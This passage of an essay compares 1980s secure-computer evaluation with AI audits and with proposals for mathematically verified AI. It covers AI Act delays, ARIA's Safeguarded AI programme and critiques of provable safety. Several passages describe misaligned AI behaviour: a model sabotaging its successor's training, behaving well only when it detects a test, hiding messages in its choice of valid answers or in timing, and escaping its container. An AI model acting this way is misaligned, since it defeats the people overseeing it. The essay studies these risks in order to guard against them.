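The assessor's finding may have been accurate, but the assessor tested the model without a database or e-mail. The shop could have prevented the leak by giving the model access only to the records of the customer who wrote in, but that restriction is part of the shop's system, not the model. Evaluators had the same problem when they rated Windows NT only as a stand-alone machine, and when two secure computers with incompatible labels formed an insecure network.

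Some dangers arise before a model has outside customers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could also, while it is still used only inside the company, interfere with its successor's training. Apollo sells no certificates for finished models and has an interest in deeper access, but the timing of the attack supports its case.

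One response is to assess the company that develops the AI. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined participating companies' most capable internal models and how the companies used and monitored AI. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of new model releases. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and management. But even a thorough assessment of a developer cannot cover every organisation that later connects the model to a database.

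The AI Act regulates systems according to their intended use, so an assessment of hiring software can consider the data, the users and the human checks around the model. The drawback is that this approach requires many assessments, because one model may be used in thousands of products and each update to it may affect them all. An agency that built a network of rated computers in the 1980s faced the same work on a smaller scale.

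### Europe's missing standards

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them. According to *The National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a year later than planned.

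Missing standards were a major reason for the postponement. Under the Act, a system that follows the official European standards has a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it meets the corresponding requirements. In 2025, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that the standards bodies were expected to deliver in August of that year. The AI cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282* (2026), was still a draft in July 2026. The European Commission cited the late standards when it proposed the postponement in November 2025. It wanted the duties to start once standards or other guidance were ready, and by the two dates at the latest.

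The lack of standards best explains why the duties could not start smoothly in 2026, but moving the date was also a political choice. The Act lets developers show compliance without the standards, so lawmakers could have kept the original date and accepted a confused and expensive start. The postponement was part of a wider effort to lighten the EU's digital rules for business. The Commission also pointed to governments that had been slow to appoint the authorities and assessment bodies the Act needs.

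The NCSC refused to correct criteria it had already published. The EU made nearly the opposite mistake by setting a legal deadline before anyone had written the detailed standards. In both cases, vendors could not tell what passing would require. Each postponement of the EU deadline also gives companies a reason to delay compliance work in case the date moves again.

The American arrangements are exposed to policy changes of another kind, because they depend largely on promises. In about two months, OpenAI went from Altman's pledge of employee-like access to a programme that Transluce called "not comparable" to it. Government testing bodies also work through voluntary agreements. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced cooperation with the American and British institutes and argued that testing for national security risks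 needs expertise that only such bodies and the agencies around them have. If that is right, private assessors cannot fully replace the government, and a change in government priorities could weaken testing, much as the NSA's reorganisations may have discouraged vendors.

### Few developers and a worried public

AI assessment has a large economic advantage over A1 projects such as LOCK, which had few possible buyers to share the cost. A frontier developer sells the same few models to most of its customers, so it can spread the cost of an assessment over all of them. In this respect an AI audit resembles a C2 evaluation of a vendor's standard operating system. There are also few frontier developers, so a modest number of skilled teams could cover them. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so the work can continue without customers who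 pay for certificates.

Concern about the threat is also far greater than it was among the agencies that resisted the Orange Book. By September 2026, Cotra writes, a number of researchers and industry leaders thought the risk of losing control of AI was urgent enough to justify slowing development soon. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some training to improve safety. This concern gives developers a reason to seek outside assessment even if no customer asks for it. But that reason could weaken if the incidents stop, and a developer that fears falling behind may offer less access than it promised.

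AI systems are also harder to assess than A1 systems were. The NCSC could define what an A1 system had to prevent and keep its design unchanged long enough to study it. AI assessors have no comparable definition of safe behaviour, and a model may behave differently when it is tested. Apollo lists "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, among the limits of testing a finished model. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass repeatedly, which is one reason assessors want to read its reasoning and training records as well as its answers.

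## Which causes threaten mathematically verified AI

A mathematical proof would cover every case its assumptions allow, so it would hold even if a model behaved differently when it detected a test. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in powerful AI. It points out that OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

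Proposals to prove AI safe revive an aim that the Orange Book dropped when class A2 was deleted. Proving code correct was then too expensive for any commercial product. Machine-checked proof has since become far cheaper, so cost is less of a threat to verified AI. Mismatch is still a threat, because a correct proof can cover the wrong property.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call their approach "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts:

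- The world model describes mathematically what would happen if the AI took a given action.
- The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, for example that the chance of a collision stays below a set limit.
- The verifier works out whether the AI's behaviour meets the specification in that model, and produces a proof or a bound on the chance of failure.

Suppose an AI proposes how to route electricity through a national grid. The verifier uses the world model to calculate the load on every line, and approves the plan only if it can show the risk of an overload is low enough. The AI can be a huge neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier checks only the plan. Schell's security kernel worked similarly, as a small trusted core that checked what a large untrusted system tried to do.

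Dalrymple and colleagues grade the world model, the specification and the verifier on separate scales, so a system could have an excellent proof and a poor world model. World models range from none, through simulators learned from data, to models that experts have fully audited or derived from the laws of physics. Specifications run from level 0 to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every situation. Verifiers run from 0 to 10, and only the top three levels give strong guarantees.

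The paper gives a formula for how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the proof covers *n* steps, the AI will meet its specification in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this minimum is 99 per cent over 10 steps but 37 per cent over 1,000. People have to estimate ε from evidence, so the guarantee still depends partly on observation.

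One remedy is to prove less at a time. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes a design in which an advanced AI runs a system while a simpler controller stands by. The verifier checks only a couple of steps ahead that the simpler controller could still bring the system back to safety. If not, the simpler controller takes over at once. This works for a machine with a safe state to return to, but it would help less with an AI that gives advice, because the advice can't be taken back once people have read it.

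The world model also doesn't have to predict everything exactly to be correct. Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. Designers can likewise allow for a range of human behaviour and require the plan to be safe across that range. But the wider the range, the fewer plans will pass, and a model in which people might do anything would rule out almost every plan that involves them.

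### Programs in place of neural networks

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed a more radical change. They expected that the powerful AI systems people actually put to use would mostly not be neural networks. Their scheme works like this:

1. A neural network learns how to do a task.
2. AI tools work out what it has learned and rewrite that as an ordinary program.
3. AI writes a proof that the program meets a specification, which people have written with AI's help.
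4. Secure hardware checks the proof and refuses to run any program that lacks one.

The A1 class required only a design proof. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs about both the code and the hardware. They argue that neural networks are better than other software at learning but have no special advantage once learning is over, so a verified replacement could run just as efficiently.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example. An automated tool examined a network that had learned to add numbers, then wrote Python code that did the same. The researchers then proved in Dafny, a language for verified software, that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly. Unlike addition, most of what a chatbot does has no exact definition.

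Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, doubts that human-readable programs can match machine learning at the tasks it does best. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he also says that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Ammann largely agrees, as does Omohundro in a comment on her article, but both reply that their schemes do not require a proof about the network.

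| Proposal | What the proof is about |
|---|---|
| Dalrymple and colleagues | Usually an AI's outputs, such as a plan or a control action, judged against a world model |
| Tegmark and Omohundro | A program that replaces the neural network, and the hardware that runs it |
| Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, since 2026 | Software and hardware, starting with components that matter for cybersecurity |

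### The falling cost of proof

In the 1980s, specialists in code proof verified perhaps two to six lines of a program per working day. In August 2026, AI agents took about eleven days to produce a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. The agents wrote 13 million lines, or nearly 1.2 million a day, The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports.

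The older rate counts lines of program and the newer one counts lines of proof, so they can be compared only roughly. If each line of LOCK's trusted computing base needed 100 lines of proof, the whole proof would run to about 11.6 million lines, slightly less than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One specialist working at the 1980s rate would have needed more than a working lifetime. Even if each line needed 1,000 lines of proof, agents working at the speed of the Fermat project would finish in a little over three months. This comparison indicates only scale, because software brings difficulties that number theory does not, such as several processes running at once.

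Faster proof also weakens Neumann's objection that vendors would always be several releases ahead of the proof. A vendor that can prove a new release in days or weeks can keep the proof up to date.

People also don't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a very small program can check the proof even if it was hard to find. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker with only 300 lines of Python, which a person can read, whereas some of LOCK's staff had doubts about their checker.

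Mathematics has one large advantage over software, because mathematicians usually agree on what they want to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes an automatic comparison which confirmed that the agents had proved the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Most commercial programs have no agreed statement of everything they should do, so no such comparison is possible.

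### Testing cheap proof on real software

The best older evidence that verified software can resist attack comes from HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan published in May 2026, that the programme's verified components, which included the small operating system kernel seL4, held up under sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard. Lipner had complained that evaluated commercial products fared no better under attack than others, but the vendors of those evaluated products had rarely proved anything about their code.

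HACMS did not show that verification was affordable for large systems. Ammann notes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, wants to find out whether AI has changed this. *Safeguarded AI*, the page for the ARIA programme that Ammann directs, lists eight new projects sharing £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

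ARIA wants components fit for real use. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* puts the award for building them at £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. The teams work in eight-week sprints so they can adjust their ambitions as the tools change, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. ARIA describes the projects as a test of whether high-assurance security is now practical at scale. Until the teams report results, the speed of proof in mathematics is stronger evidence about what AI can prove than about what a software company would have to pay.

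The cost explanation also depends on the shortage of buyers. SCOMP sold fewer than 30 copies, whereas a verified component inside Android would spread its cost over millions of devices. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a similar saving for AI. They argue that once somebody has written a good specification and built the verification tools, developers could check each new AI system against the specification fairly cheaply.

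It would be much harder to get the industry to adopt Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme. Vendors stopped at B1 because B2 meant redesigning their operating systems, and this scheme would require developers to replace their neural networks and chipmakers to change their hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro would create demand through a worldwide law requiring powerful hardware to reject unproved code. Agencies often waived the Orange Book's far milder requirements, which is a discouraging precedent for such a law.

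### A plan that meets its specification

Even if proofs become easier to produce, people can still specify the wrong property. Suppose a health service asks an AI to distribute a scarce drug. Hospitals place 1,000 orders a week, and the warehouse has enough for 900. The specification requires at least 99 per cent of accepted orders to arrive within two days.

1. The AI proposes to refuse 100 orders from small hospitals as soon as they come in.
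2. It schedules the other 900 for delivery within two days.
3. The verifier, using an accurate model of the stock, the lorries and the roads, proves that every accepted order will arrive on time. It approves the plan.
4. Patients at the small hospitals go without the drug.

The proof and the world model contain no mistakes, but the people who wrote the specification were worried about late deliveries and did not think about refusals. If they change the specification to count every order, no plan can pass, because the stock covers only 90 per cent of orders. They then have to decide which patients should come first, which a theorem prover cannot do for them.

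System Z had a similar fault, since it met the formal definition of security while disclosing every secret. Even when the property being proved is sensible, a sound proof can leave out a great deal. Most of the flaws the team found in LOCK's mail guard had nothing to do with multilevel security, the subject of the proofs.

Dalrymple and colleagues take this problem seriously and cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Delivery time may be a fair sign of good service while people run the warehouse in the usual way, but an AI that searches millions of plans is more likely to find one that scores well and serves patients badly. The specification therefore has to become more accurate as the AI gets better at planning.

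Safety is especially hard to specify for a chatbot. A developer might require that it never give harmful advice, but whether advice does harm depends on who receives it and what they do next, so the world model would need a great deal of detail about people. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but someone would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Under either rule, people disagree about what counts as harm.

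In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hard steps were writing the code and proving it correct. They wanted people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. Since then, AI has made most progress on coding and proof. In a 2026 plan, Ammann therefore expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions. The plan funds tools that help people examine these by finding edge cases and counterexamples. Such tools might well have caught the refused orders. They can show people a bad plan that the rules allow, but people still have to recognise it as bad.

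### Dickson's objections and the replies

The most detailed published criticism is Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Its main argument is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the dangers of AI arise in the physical world. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to show that bugs would not cause the lander's software to fail, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. By one estimate, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80 per cent.

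Ammann accepts that a guarantee concerns a model of the world, but replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world. In a formal model, those assumptions are at least explicit, so other people can challenge them. She also mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. Its designers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. But, as Ammann says, nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's errors, so it is an example of a useful model, not a guarantee.

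The sharpest disagreement is about machines that make DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI would not produce biochemical designs unless they were "provably safe for humans". Dickson objected that nobody could prove this about a new virus without simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

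Ammann answers that the check can be much simpler if it errs on the side of caution. A computer could compare each of the virus's proteins with those on the surface of human cells, and model whether any pair would let the virus in. If none would, the virus cannot infect people. The test would reject some useful gene therapies. It would also miss a danger that Dickson mentions, that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell. Ammann admits that her wider plan for defending against new diseases is beyond current capabilities.

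Omohundro gave a different answer when Hatfield-Dodds made a similar objection. He said that he and Tegmark meant a board of experts, not a computer, to decide which sequences are safe. The board would draw up a list, and the machine would provably make nothing else. This is much more practical, although the wording of the 2023 paper gave critics good reason to expect more. The proof would show that the machine obeys the list, but the public would have to trust the board's choice of sequences.

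Dickson also accuses the advocates of promising failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, replied that the approach requires only a known limit on the risk. That is a fair reading of the 2024 paper, which allows for probabilities throughout. Dickson answered that a DNA machine that makes a weapon 1 per cent of the time offers little reassurance, and that proving even a weak limit would take nearly as much modelling as proving a strong one. But a power company might gain a lot from a proven 1 per cent limit on some kinds of fault.

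Another objection is that buyers cannot easily tell whether their machine is the one in the proof. Somebody may have changed a circuit or added a trap door, as Karger and Schell did with Multics. Users of an Internet chatbot cannot even see the machine. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, and agrees that the hardware would have to be trustworthy too. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.

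### Hidden messages in correct answers

Verified AI could also bring back the problem of covert channels. If a problem has many correct solutions, an AI could use its choice among them to pass a hidden message to another program or a person. The verifier would approve whichever solution the AI chose, because all of them meet the specification.

Ammann's remedy is to require a second proof, showing that the solution is the only one possible. The AI can then only give the answer or refuse to give it, so it can send at most one bit each time. If that is too strict, the designers could limit the number of acceptable solutions. With 1,024 acceptable solutions, for example, the AI could send 10 bits per answer.

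A commenter on Ammann's article pointed out that the AI could still send signals by varying how quickly it answers questions or how much energy it uses on them. Developers of multilevel systems had the same problem with the scheduler, but an agency could decide how much leakage to accept. Setting a limit is harder when the messages are meant to manipulate people, because nobody knows how many bits manipulation takes.

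### Narrow guarantees and general safety

Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape and turned down an offer to be a co-author, complains that advocates change the subject. When they discuss whether proof is feasible, they talk about well-understood, closed systems. When they discuss why it matters, they talk about advanced AI in general. The complaint is easier to assess if the guarantees are set side by side:

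| Guarantee | What people must write down | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can log in without valid credentials | The login rules | An intruder can steal a password or tamper with the hardware |
| A DNA machine makes only sequences on a list | The list | The experts may approve a harmful sequence |
| An AI's plan keeps a power grid within its limits | The limits and a model of the grid | The grid may do something that the model leaves out |
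| A chatbot never gives harmful advice | A definition of harm and a model of the people who might act on the advice | Nobody has an adequate version of either |

Tegmark and Omohundro call a specification for the login rule "quite easy" to write, and most engineers would probably agree. Ammann thinks proofs suit power grids and supply chains, but she does not expect them to make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended. She also excludes problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She defends a more modest programme than Tegmark and Omohundro did in their 2023 paper, which called provable safety the only path to controlling AI as capable as people.

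That paper relies partly on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable AI may find. The argument gives engineers a good reason to prove the properties they have written down, but it doesn't help with harms missing from the specification, such as refusing orders from small hospitals.

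Another commenter, writing under Dickson's article, describes how this limits even ordinary software. A program proven to always behave as intended might still send a series of innocent requests to an Internet database and trigger an unknown bug there. To rule this out, the proof would need a description of every system the program might contact. It would be easier to prove that a program contacts nothing, but such a program would be useless for many jobs.

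Safeguarded AI has moved towards narrower guarantees. ARIA originally wanted to show that powerful AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would persuade governments and companies to put all powerful AI behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a plan to develop specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple, then the director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for that work into verification tools.

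ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, citing the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers. Ammann, who had by then replaced Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The change does not show that world models are impossible, and ARIA still hopes to extend the programme to power grids and medical devices. But even with £59 million and some of the idea's strongest supporters, ARIA chose to start with software, where specifications are easiest to write.

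ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Cybersecurity Solicitation* (2026) makes a correspondingly limited promise that proof can confine a system to its specification and so remove whole classes of attack. This would help with AI safety, for instance by making it harder for attackers to steal a powerful model or for an AI agent to break out of the software that contains it. But an agent with permission to send e-mail could still deceive the recipient without breaking any rule that the container enforces.
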